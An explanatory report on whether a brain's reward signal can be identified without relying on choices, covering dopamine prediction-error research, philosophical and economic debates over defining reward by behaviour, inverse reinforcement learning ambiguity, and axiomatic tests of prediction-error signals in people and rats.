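# Can neuroscience identify a brain's reward signal without relying on choices?

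## What a reward signal is and what independence from choice would mean

A reward signal is activity in the brain that scores how good an outcome is and drives learning from it. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have looked for such signals mostly by finding out what an animal or a person will choose or work for, then searching for brain activity that rises and falls with those choices. This method has been productive, but a signal selected for matching an animal's choices cannot easily serve as separate evidence of why the animal made them. Whether reward signals can be identified without relying on choices also matters to some AI safety researchers, because they compare the brain's reward system with the process that trains an AI.

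A thirsty rat presses a lever for drops of water until it has drunk enough. One candidate for the reward signal in its brain is the response to water on the tongue. Another is the response to the change in its blood some minutes later, once the gut has absorbed the water. A 2023 review, *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, describes how thirst begins when neurons in two small structures that lack the usual barrier between blood and brain sense how concentrated the blood has become. When experimenters switch on some of these neurons with light, the animal starts to drink at once, and animals seem to want the stimulation to end. So the rat may be pressing to get something good or to get rid of something bad, and the presses would look the same either way.

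Anatomy does not settle what counts as a reward, because reward has no receptor of its own, as Schultz (2015) explains in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*. The eye has receptors for light, so researchers can specify a visual stimulus physically before studying behaviour. Water, by contrast, reaches the brain through touch, taste and the other ordinary senses, and some further step inside the brain has to give it value. Schultz concludes that rewards are defined by the behaviour they produce, which invites the charge of circularity. Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, describes the same gap from the perspective of computer science. The designer of a learning program writes the rule that awards points, but a rat has no designer to do this. Evolved mechanisms might convert certain sensations into a score, or the score might measure progress towards a set point, such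 as the right concentration of the blood.

### Four things called reward

Part of the difficulty comes from the word "reward." *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, a 2024 review, treats it as shorthand for several related functions and notes the resulting confusion. Four senses of the word matter here.

Water is a reinforcer for the rat if the rat comes to press a lever more often when water follows the presses. This depends on how the rat's behaviour changes over time, whatever the rat feels. Water or food can also drive learning when an animal does nothing to earn it, as when Pavlov's dog came to salivate at a bell because food often followed.

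A preference shows only when there are options. If a rat has two levers, one for plain water and one for sugar water, we can see which it presses. Economists define preference by consistent choices of this sort, an approach called revealed preference, which requires no view about the rat's brain.

Pleasure is how the water feels to the rat, if it feels like anything. Schultz counts pleasure among the functions of reward but considers it very hard to measure in animals, and allows that some things people enjoy may act on animals through innate mechanisms, without pleasure. Researchers have also been wrong about what produces pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recalls that the dominant theory in the 1980s held that the brain chemical dopamine produces the pleasure of drugs, food and sex. On that theory, if drugs made an addict's dopamine system more sensitive,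 the addict should get the same enjoyment from a smaller dose, but nobody thought that this described addiction.

The last sense comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well from scores alone. Here reward is a number that a rule, the reward function, assigns to each state or outcome, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. For simplicity, this report uses "reward" only for this number and calls the other three senses reinforcer, preference and pleasure. Looking for the brain's reward signal then means asking which activity, if any, has the same function as the number in the algorithm. That activity may not be in a single place. Many brain areas send information about food, water, pain and other things to the neurons that release dopamine, and the number may correspond only to the net effect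 of all these inputs.

### Reward, value and the error between them

Reinforcement learning separates reward from value, which is the total future reward that a learner predicts from a state, a cue or an action. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has high value because it leads to the coffee. An agent that learns this way picks the option with the higher value, so its choices are only indirect evidence of reward, through its predictions. For example, a rat may prefer one lever to another because of what that lever leads to three steps later.

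Learners of this kind improve their predictions with a temporal-difference (TD) error, usually written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V(now) and V(next) are the values of the states the learner is leaving and entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future. The learner changes V(now) by δ times a learning rate, raising it when things turn out better than predicted and δ is positive, and lowering it when they turn out worse and δ is negative. The TD error is the moment-by-moment form of the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted.

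Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and one unit of juice follows. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all values start at zero. Because the light is unpredictable, the value of the moment before it stays at zero. The light itself carries no reward, so the error at the light is 0 + V(light) − 0, which is the light's current value. Nothing follows the juice, so the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − V(light).

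| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error at the light | Error at juice time | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, juice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, juice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4, juice withheld | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Over three trials the error moves from the juice to the light. On the fourth trial the learner predicts 0.875 and gets nothing, so the error at the usual time of the juice is 0 + 0 − 0.875. This pattern made the theory famous in neuroscience because Schultz and colleagues had recorded a very similar one from dopamine neurons in monkeys. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews how the neurons match the theory. They fire in response to an unexpected reward, fire less to it as a cue comes to predict it, respond to the cue instead, and pause when an expected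 reward fails to arrive.

The second trial shows why a prediction-error signal is not a reward signal. The error is 0.5 at the light and 0.5 at the juice, although the reward is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. With more training, the error at the juice shrinks towards zero while the reward stays at 1. The reward can be recovered by rearranging the equation into r = δ − γV(next) + V(now), but this requires knowing both values and γ as well as δ. From a perfect recording of the error alone, we could not tell how much of a burst came from reward and how much from a change in prediction.

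### The parts of the brain and the tools

Dopamine neurons make and release dopamine. In mammals, most of those that matter here lie in two clusters in the midbrain, one of which is the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Much of their output goes to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain, where well-timed dopamine changes the strength of connections from the cortex. The lower part of the striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, where many of the experiments take place. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes. Researchers at Washington University School of Medicine let monkeys choose between juices and found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire faster for a more enticing offer, and that altering their activity altered the monkeys' choices.

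Four tools supply most of the evidence. Fine electrodes record the electrical pulses of single neurons with millisecond timing. Dopamine sensors are proteins that glow more brightly when dopamine binds to them, so an optical fibre can track dopamine release at one site in a living animal. Optogenetics puts light-sensitive proteins into a chosen type of neuron so that experimenters can switch those neurons on or off with light. It is the only one of the four that tests causes directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect measure of neural activity, but it needs no surgery and is the usual method in people.

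### Choice and other behaviour

Here, a choice is a selection among options that determines what the animal gets. The boundary is not sharp, because even pressing a single lever is in a sense a choice between pressing it and doing something else. But much behaviour clearly falls outside the definition.

Licking is a movement by which an animal takes in what is already there, and brain activity at the moment of reward may come from that movement rather than the reward. The 2024 study *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning of goal-directed whisker-to-lick sensorimotor transformations in mice* addressed this by comparing licks that brought water with similar licks that brought none. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose quickly when thirsty mice got water, and the comparison between rewarded and unrewarded licks gave the strongest evidence that the rise was related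 to the water. The rise was much weaker in sated mice. However, the experimenters monitored only licking, so changes in facial expression or posture could still account for part of the signal.

Facial reactions depend less on choice, since an experimenter can put the fluid directly into the animal's mouth. Sugar typically makes a rat protrude its tongue and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape and rub its chin. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a 2015 review, reports related reactions in mice, horses, apes and human infants. It also lists plain water among the tastes that produce neutral reactions. A thirsty rat may well react differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that everything a rat will work for also produces signs of pleasure.

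Learning is a change in what an animal does later, and it can happen without the animal choosing between options, as it did with Pavlov's dog. But experimenters often test for learning by offering a choice, so an experiment that seems to involve no choice during training may still rely on one in the final test.

### Three degrees of independence

"Without relying on choices" can mean three things of increasing strictness.

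The weakest form of independence requires only that people make no choices while their brain activity is measured. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues met this requirement in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014). They recorded people's neural responses to items when they were not making decisions, then used those responses to predict what they would choose. The predictions extended to new items and new groups of people. But the prediction models were built from data that paired neural responses with choices, so the researchers still relied on choices to interpret brain activity. A similar limit applies to a 2023 fMRI study, *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods*. It measured orbitofrontal responses to food texture, then tested whether they were related to what the same 20 people ate at a lunch of three curries that differed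 in fat and sugar. Work in neuroeconomics often relies on choice even more openly. In the standard strategy, as Haas describes it, researchers infer the value of each option from a participant's choices and then compare those values with neural signals.

A stricter requirement is that choice play no part in calibrating or defining the signal. Facial reactions are the main candidate for a measure that meets it. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, a study from March 2026, the experimenters injected a drug into a small region of a rat's brain and later ran a weak sugar solution into its mouth. They filmed its face and scored the tongue protrusions and paw licks. The rat made no choice, and the score did not depend on what rats choose. Choice might still enter indirectly, because scientists class sugar as a good taste partly on the grounds that animals seek it out. Human infants show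 the same reactions, which partly answers this objection. Even if that answer succeeds, the measure still relies on behaviour, and it measures pleasure, which may or may not accompany reward in the algorithmic sense.

Under the strictest standard, identifying a reward signal would involve no behaviour at all. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) came close to meeting it. The team imaged VTA dopamine neurons in thirsty mice that had five minutes to drink. About 22% of the neurons became active in time with the licking. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was already gone, 39% of the neurons became active in a later wave. To remove licking altogether, the team infused water directly into the stomach. The late activity appeared again about 14 minutes after the infusion started and lasted for half an hour, without any gross change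 in movement. It was smaller in mice that were not thirsty, and salty water, which dehydrates, produced net inhibition instead.

Those results show much of what one would want from a behaviour-free reward signal. The activity rises when the body gets what it needs, falls when it gets the opposite, and depends on how great the need is. However, a gauge of blood concentration could show much the same pattern, and the recordings cannot distinguish between the two. To find out what the activity does, Grove and colleagues used a behavioural test. They gave mice two flavoured solutions, and each lick sent water into the stomach for one flavour and saline for the other. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, but the preference did not form when the team silenced the VTA dopamine neurons after drinking ended. This is good evidence that the late activity drives learning, but the test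 of learning was a choice between two bottles. The outcome might also have been different if the mice had had to press a lever, since earlier attempts to make animals work for fluid delivered only to the stomach had failed.

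## Theory: is it circular to define reward by behaviour?

Psychologists faced the charge of circularity long before anyone recorded from dopamine neurons. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that an animal tends to repeat actions that lead to a satisfying state of affairs. To avoid relying on what the animal feels, he defined such a state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. The psychologist Leo Postman pointed out that a critic could then reduce the law to saying that animals do what they do because they do it. In his view, researchers usually have to run a learning experiment to discover whether a state is satisfying, so they cannot then give satisfaction as the cause of the learning.

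### Meehl's answer

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied by separating two kinds of circularity. A definition is circular if it relies on the term it is meant to define. "A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens the responses just before it" is not circular in this sense, because we can measure the strength of a response without knowing anything about reinforcers. A proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion, and Meehl knew of no serious theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect that way. But the law could still be impossible to disprove, because something always follows an action, if only the feeling of having moved. Whenever an action becomes more frequent, we could pick something that followed it and call that the reinforcer.

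To show how the law can fail, Meehl imagines a Martian scientist who has never felt hunger or satisfaction watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns right about half the time, but after many runs it almost always does. Turning right takes it towards a green wall, into a box with knots in the wood, slightly closer to the North Pole, and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. It can then state a narrow law: if a rat has not eaten recently, sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. The experiments could have come out differently, so the law has factual content.

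The Martian then tries the seeds on other behaviour and finds that they also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. Meehl calls a reinforcer trans-situational if it can strengthen any response the species can learn. He allows some exceptions. For example, it would be almost impossible to train a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box, but we can name the competing response, which is eating the liver. After trying many other reinforcers, the Martian concludes that all of them are trans-situational. Meehl calls this conclusion the Weak Law of Effect.

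A result would count against the Weak Law if water made thirsty rats press a lever more often but never made them pull a chain more often, even though other experiments had shown that rats can learn to pull chains. Water would then be a reinforcer in one situation but not in another. If water passes such tests, "the rat learned to pull the chain because water followed" is an ordinary causal explanation. Meehl compares it to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring, which isn't circular even though people had to learn from experiments what springs do. He also describes a Strong Law, under which every learned increase in response strength requires a trans-situational reinforcer. One clear case of learning without such a reinforcer would refute it.

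Meehl's argument removes the circularity, but behaviour still defines what a reinforcer is, because a new stimulus must be seen to strengthen at least one response before it is classed as one. Meehl considered and rejected other definitions. A definition based on pleasure would leave out unconscious motives and could not be applied to simpler animals. A definition based on physical properties would have to start from a list of stimuli already known to be reinforcing. A definition based on events inside the body would require knowing what neural events all reinforcers had in common, which nobody knew in 1950. Neuroscience might be able to answer this last objection, since it was about the state of knowledge at the time.

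Schultz, writing 65 years later with far more knowledge of those neural events, still relies on behaviour, which he compares to the radio telescope in astronomy. In his account, how much an animal values something is private, and researchers measure it through approach and choice. He adds that neuronal signals physically implement the theorists' variables and so confirm that the concepts are valid. That argument is reasonable, but it does not help where researchers picked out a signal because it matched an animal's choices, as with the juice-choosing monkeys.

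### Revealed preference and "mindless economics"

Economists rely on choice as a matter of principle in the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed from 1938. The theory assumes that people choose rationally. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same price, she reveals a preference for apples, and to be consistent she should not buy pears when she next faces the same options. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can give each option a number, its utility, so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. On the strictest reading, these numbers only summarise her choices, so saying that she chose apples because they had more utility for her would not explain her choice.

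The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict view of this kind in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models are only about choices, so brain data can neither support nor refute them. In their view, choice data can distinguish models that predict different choices, and any difference between models that predict the same choices is of no interest to economics. They also opposed judging welfare by "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of by the utility inferred from people's choices. A 2006 commentary on Econlib granted that findings about one subject cannot contradict a theory about another, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. The dispute was about whether economics and brain science are that separate.

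In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies that Gul and Pesendorfer's first argument is simply a definition of economics. He also disputes their statement that neuroeconomists had no example of using brain imaging to measure a feature of choice. Many people avoid bets when they do not know the odds. Camerer and his colleagues estimated the strength of this aversion in each person from their choices, and found that people with less of it had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. By extending the trend to zero activity, they predicted that the parameter for this aversion would be 0.85 in patients with damage to this area. The patients' choices later gave an estimate of 0.82.

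The researchers made this successful prediction without using the choices of the people it was about. However, they had used the first group's choices to work out what a given level of brain activity meant, so they still needed choices for calibration, as Smith, Bernheim and colleagues did later.

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between the two camps. He writes a person's choice as y = f(x, ω), where x stands for the things economists usually observe, such as prices and income, and ω for everything else. Neuroeconomists split f into a process that produces neural activity, z = Z(x, ω), and a process that turns this activity into a choice, y = Y(z, x, ω). Many pairs of Z and Y could give the same f, and Bernheim understands why an economist who wants to know how a sales tax affects spending may not care which pair is correct. But he points out that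 the choice data economists need are sometimes missing and rarely come from ideal conditions, so neural data might help.

Someone looking for a reward signal is interested in Z and Y themselves. Two brains that always led to the same choices could contain different reward signals, or one of them might contain none. So even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, their argument gives neuroscientists no reason to study only choices.

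Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against the view that there is nothing behind choices to find. They hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which also cannot be observed directly. Theories in many sciences are about more than the evidence for them. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. The available evidence can also change, since better instruments have repeatedly made new things observable. Dietrich and List see no reason in principle for economists to ignore what people say or what happens in their brains. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

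But Dietrich and List do not think that preferences can be reduced to brain processes. They treat the mind as a higher level of description than the brain, and agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not replace decision theory with neuroscience. So one can accept their case for real preferences and still doubt that any particular group of neurons encodes them.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts that utility is a single thing neuroscientists could look for. In traditional decision theory, utility represents preferences inferred from choices. Other researchers connect it with how good an experience feels, and some hold that particular brain areas literally compute it. In *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013), Fumagalli distinguishes three notions of utility and argues against basing decision theory on a neural or psychological one. In *(F)utility Exposed* (2022),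 he argues that attempts to measure utility in the brain face severe problems, and that even a reliable measure could not directly show which policies make people better off.

This is a good objection to the search for a single true utility. If one brain area tracked what a person chooses and another tracked what she enjoys, the question of which area held her real utility might have no answer. But researchers could still study both. A signal that scores outcomes and drives learning is a narrower target than true utility, and it doesn't also need to measure pleasure or welfare.

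### The same choices, opposite rewards

If an animal has a reward function, could we work it out just by watching its behaviour? AI researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in 2000, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one of their motives was to model how people and animals learn.

Even when an agent is close to rational, its behaviour does not fully determine its reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. If we add Φ(now) − γΦ(next) to the reward at every step, averaging over possible next states when the transition is random, the agent behaves exactly as before.

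For example, suppose that pressing a lever turns on a light, that juice always follows the light, and that γ is 1. One rat gets a reward of 0 when the light comes on and 1 when the juice arrives. Now let Φ be −1 for the light and 0 for everything else. The reward when the light comes on becomes 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, and the reward for the juice becomes 1 + (−1) − 0 = 0. If a second rat has these rewards, its total is also 1, so the two rats press equally often. To tell them apart, we could stop the juice from following the light and give the rats time to learn this. The first rat should stop pressing and the second should carry on.

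*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper ambiguity, which more experiments of this sort may never remove. The paper divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. The first theorem states that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

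A thirsty rat that can press one lever for water or another for salty water might always press the one for water. At least three explanations would fit this behaviour.

| Account | Reward for water | Reward for salty water | How the rat chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Presses the water lever regardless |

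All three predict the same presses but assign them different rewards. If an experimenter made the rat take the salty water instead, the rational rat would lose one unit of reward, the anti-rational rat would gain one, and the rat with the fixed habit would neither gain nor lose.

Watching the rat for longer would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, but the ambiguity remains. For any planner and reward function, we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before acting, and the behaviour will be the same.

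Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the anti-rational account of the rat is about as simple as the rational one, because reversing the signs twice adds very little to the program. They prove this result for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account of people is more complex than the fixed-habit account, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, as well as describe what people do.

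Researchers therefore have to add something to the choices, usually an assumption about the planner, such as that a thirsty rat is fairly good at getting what is rewarding when it only has to press a lever. This rules out the anti-rational rat and is plausible because an animal that sought out the worst outcomes would probably not survive for long. But the argument from survival assumes that reward roughly follows what helps the animal live and reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption about people, whose goals they think are certainly not the same as evolution's. A wrong assumption may also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still gives a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's own.

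To test the fixed-habit account, we could let the rat drink as much water as it wants and then see whether it still presses the lever. It should continue for a while if it presses out of simple habit, and stop if it presses for the reward. But a more elaborate habit, such as "press the water lever when thirsty", would also make the rat stop, so the experiment distinguishes the two explanations only if we assume that habits are simple.

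The remaining option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and wrongly believe his hand is better. Suppose we could read the program she runs. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call here, but reading the one Alice runs would show which goal she has.

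This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and neurons have no names. Suppose some neurons in the rat's brain fire more for water than for salty water. They might encode the reward, or just the taste of salt with the sign reversed. We would also need to know how the rest of the brain uses their firing. If the firing strengthens whatever the rat did just before, it works as a positive score. An anti-rational brain that stored −1 for water and strengthened the actions that led to low numbers would learn the same way as a rational brain with the signs reversed. So if we define reward by its effect on learning, facts about mechanism could settle its sign.

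### Reward as a role in learning

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder define reward this way. Pober (2024) sets out their view in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* before proposing a change to it. For Arpaly and Schroeder, something is a reward for an organism if it triggers the specific sort of learning that reinforcement learning describes. They define desiring something as having a brain that treats it as a reward when it arrives. In one of their examples, an inexperienced dancer called Juan moves back in step with his partner, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward for him, and he desires it or something it stands for, such as her approval.

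On this theory, behaviour is evidence of reward but does not define it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. A theory that equates desire with a tendency to act implies that he wants the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny this, because nothing in the story implies that turning on a radio triggers the right kind of learning. The man is like the rat with the fixed habit, and recordings from his brain could in principle confirm this.

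In a reward system of this kind, one part calculates how much reward has arrived and another predicts how much will arrive. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the first part, but Pober objects that desires are states of the second. In Pober's example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. Her brain was already set up to treat the taste as a reward, so Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she desired frog legs before she tried them.

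Treating desires as predictions of reward matters for addiction, where the system predicts more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder consider this an error in prediction, so they conclude that addictive behaviour does not come from the addict's real desires and that the addict is less responsible for it. That argument fails if desires are themselves predictions.

The objection seems right about Marge, but it applies to their account of desire, not their definition of reward. It even depends on the difference between reward and predicted reward. A more serious difficulty for finding reward in the brain is knowing which system does this kind of learning. Schroeder identifies this system with a circuit that includes the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, but Pober acknowledges that other researchers question whether this circuit computes reward at all. One way to test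 such a claim is to work out what pattern any reward prediction error would have to show, whatever the animal finds rewarding. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean did this with a short set of axioms.

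## Theory: testing for a prediction error without assuming what is rewarding

Researchers who look for a prediction error in the brain usually begin by deciding what is rewarding. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, gives the example of a 2003 imaging study by O'Doherty and colleagues. They set the reward of each fruit juice equal to how much people said they liked it, used a temporal-difference model to calculate what people should have predicted, and looked for brain activity that matched the resulting errors. If they had found no match, the brain might still have been computing prediction errors from other rewards, or learning in another way. A match can also mislead. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (2026) points out that different learning models often give errors that are highly correlated but not the same.

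In *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007), Caplin and Dean take the neural responses as data and ask whether any reward function could make those responses prediction errors. If none could, we can reject every prediction-error theory of that signal. Economists test for utility in much the same way. In one of Dean's examples, someone picks a Jaffa Cake over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over crisps, and crisps over a Jaffa Cake. We don't need to know anything about the person's tastes to see that no set of utilities can explain these choices.

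### The three axioms

In Caplin and Dean's model, a person or animal faces a lottery with known chances of various prizes and then receives one of them. Let d(z, p) be the neural response to receiving prize z from lottery p, and let e_z be the lottery that gives z for certain. Caplin and Dean had dopamine release in mind, but d could be any measure of brain activity.

The response counts as a prediction error if we can find a function r, which gives a number to every lottery, and a rule E such that

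d(z, p) = E(r(e_z), r(p))

Here r(e_z) is the reward from the prize and r(p) is the reward that the lottery led the brain to predict. E must rise with r(e_z), fall with r(p), and take the same value whenever the two are equal. Subtraction meets these conditions, but so do many other rules, so the test does not require neurons to respond in proportion to the error.

Any signal of this kind must satisfy three axioms. In the first two, z and z′ are prizes that both p and p′ can yield.

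1. Coherent prize dominance: if one prize evokes a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery. If d(z, p) > d(z′, p), then d(z, p′) > d(z′, p′).
2. Coherent lottery dominance: if a prize evokes a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same is true of every prize that both lotteries can yield. If d(z, p) > d(z, p′), then d(z′, p) > d(z′, p′).
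3. No-surprise equivalence: all prizes evoke the same response when they were certain to arrive. For any z and z′, d(z, e_z) = d(z′, e_z′).

These axioms are also sufficient when there are only two prizes, meaning that any signal that satisfies them has the required r and E, but they are not sufficient when there are three or more. Suppose lottery A gives apples or pears, B gives pears or figs, and C gives figs or apples. We can compare A with B only through the response to pears, B with C only through figs, and C with A only through apples. The responses could then imply that the brain predicts more from A than from B, more from B than from C, and more from C than from A. The three axioms allow these responses, even though no numbers could represent such predictions.

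Caplin and Dean close the gap with two continuity conditions. Uniform continuity requires that small changes to the prize or the lottery cause only small changes in d. Separation requires that if two prizes evoke different responses from one lottery, their responses differ by at least some fixed positive amount in every lottery that can yield both. In symbols, if d(z, p) ≠ d(z′, p), then the greatest lower bound of |d(z, p′) − d(z′, p′)| over all such lotteries p′ is above zero. They prove that a signal meeting both conditions has a prediction-error representation if and only if it satisfies the three axioms.

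None of the axioms mentions choice. Caplin and Dean define agreement with choice as a separate property, which a signal has if the person always chooses the available lottery with the highest r(p). They care about this property because they want the theory to matter to economists, and partly to answer Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that the two fields use the same words for different things. But a signal can satisfy the three axioms without it, and the model also covers cases in which an experimenter assigns the lottery. Choice therefore has no part in defining the signal, so the method meets the second degree of independence described in the first section.

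### How the axioms separate an error from surprise

Suppose the better of two prizes has a reward of 1 and the worse has a reward of 0. A poor lottery gives the better prize 25% of the time and a rich lottery gives it 75% of the time, so the brain predicts a reward of 0.25 from the poor lottery and 0.75 from the rich one. The table compares three signals that a brain area might carry: the prediction error, the size of the error without its sign (surprise), and the reward itself.

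| Prize and lottery | Prediction error | Surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prize, poor lottery | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Better prize, rich lottery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Worse prize, poor lottery | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Worse prize, rich lottery | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Better prize, certain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worse prize, certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction error passes the test because it is larger for the better prize regardless of the lottery, larger for the poor lottery regardless of the prize, and zero when either prize is certain.

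Surprise fails the first axiom because the better prize is more surprising than the worse one in the poor lottery (0.75 against 0.25) but less surprising in the rich lottery (0.25 against 0.75). It fails the second axiom for the same reason. The reward signal satisfies the first axiom but violates the third, because a certain good prize still evokes a larger response than a certain bad one. An experiment that used only unexpected juice could not have distinguished the three signals, because they all rise when the juice arrives.

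A signal that never changed would also pass, because the first two axioms only apply where responses differ. *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release* (Hart, 2012) therefore requires a signal to satisfy these axioms "strongly", which means there must be real differences in response between prizes and between lotteries, in consistent directions.

### Tests in people and rats

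Caplin and Dean first tested the axioms in people with the neuroscientists Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) and Dean's *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1* describe the same design. Participants could win or lose $5, and the chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Fourteen people took part, and the team excluded two who moved too much in the scanner. Each person started with $100 to gamble and completed two scanning sessions of 128 trials. The researchers could not measure dopamine directly, so they used fMRI to measure activity in the nucleus accumbens, which receives a lot of it.

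Activity there satisfied the axioms. But the team pooled the data as if they came from one person, so the result may not hold for each individual. Dean also warns that the overall pattern may combine two signals that differ in timing and size. Although the axioms do not use choices, people chose on every trial between a lottery the researchers wanted to study and a decoy.

In a 2010 paper, Rutledge and colleagues reported that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula, a region folded deep into the side of the brain, did not, so it could not be a reward prediction error, whatever we assume about which outcomes are rewarding or how the brain learns. This result shows that the test can reject a real brain signal.

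In a later fMRI study, *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (2025), the anterior insula responded more strongly to a pleasant liquid that had been 50% likely than to one that had been certain. It also responded more strongly when the liquid failed to arrive after a 50% chance than when there had been no chance of it. A signed error should have risen in the first comparison and fallen in the second. The same pattern appeared with an unpleasant liquid, and the researchers instead interpret it as an error in predicting risk.

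fMRI leaves open whether the signal in the nucleus accumbens comes from dopamine. Hart measured dopamine release there directly in rats, in a thesis experiment that later became a 2014 journal article. The method, fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, detects dopamine from the electrical current it produces at a thin carbon electrode. Rats pressed a rich lever that gave four food pellets 75% of the time and one pellet otherwise, or a poor lever with the chances reversed. On some trials both levers worked, and on others only one did. In a second version of the task, the rich lever always gave four pellets and the poor lever always gave one. Four rats completed both versions, with six working electrodes between them.

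| Axiom | What a prediction error predicts | What Hart found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pellets evoke more dopamine than one, from either lever | True in 12 of 12 comparisons |
| 2 | A prize evokes more dopamine from the poor lever, whichever prize it is | True in 10 of 12 comparisons |
| 3 | Certain prizes evoke equal amounts | More for four pellets at 4 of 6 electrodes, more for one pellet at the other 2; no significant difference |

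The evidence for the first two axioms is good for such a small experiment. It is weaker for the third, which requires two responses to be equal, because with six electrodes a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The results also depend on when dopamine is measured. Hart averaged dopamine over about a second, centred two seconds after the reward began, because that was when dopamine had most often peaked after unexpected pellets given before the session. When Hart later tried 118 different time windows, only those centred at 2.0 or 2.1 seconds gave at least ten successes for both of the first two axioms. Dopamine violated the third axiom in some windows earlier than 1 second or later than 2.5 seconds. So the experiment supports a prediction error in one brief part of the dopamine response, and dopamine may carry other information at other times.

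Hart still used choice to check that the rats knew the odds of each lottery, which the axioms assume. Hart counted a rat's recordings only after it had chosen the rich lever often enough. An experimenter could instead use a sign other than choice, such as anticipatory licking after a cue, but the check would still rely on behaviour.

### What a passing signal leaves open

Even if a signal passes every test, more than one reward function fits the data. If one r fits, so does any other that puts the prizes and lotteries in the same order, as long as we adjust E to match. For example, three prizes might have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 100. We therefore could not conclude that the third prize is twice as good as the second, or that the step from first to second matters as much as the step from second to third.

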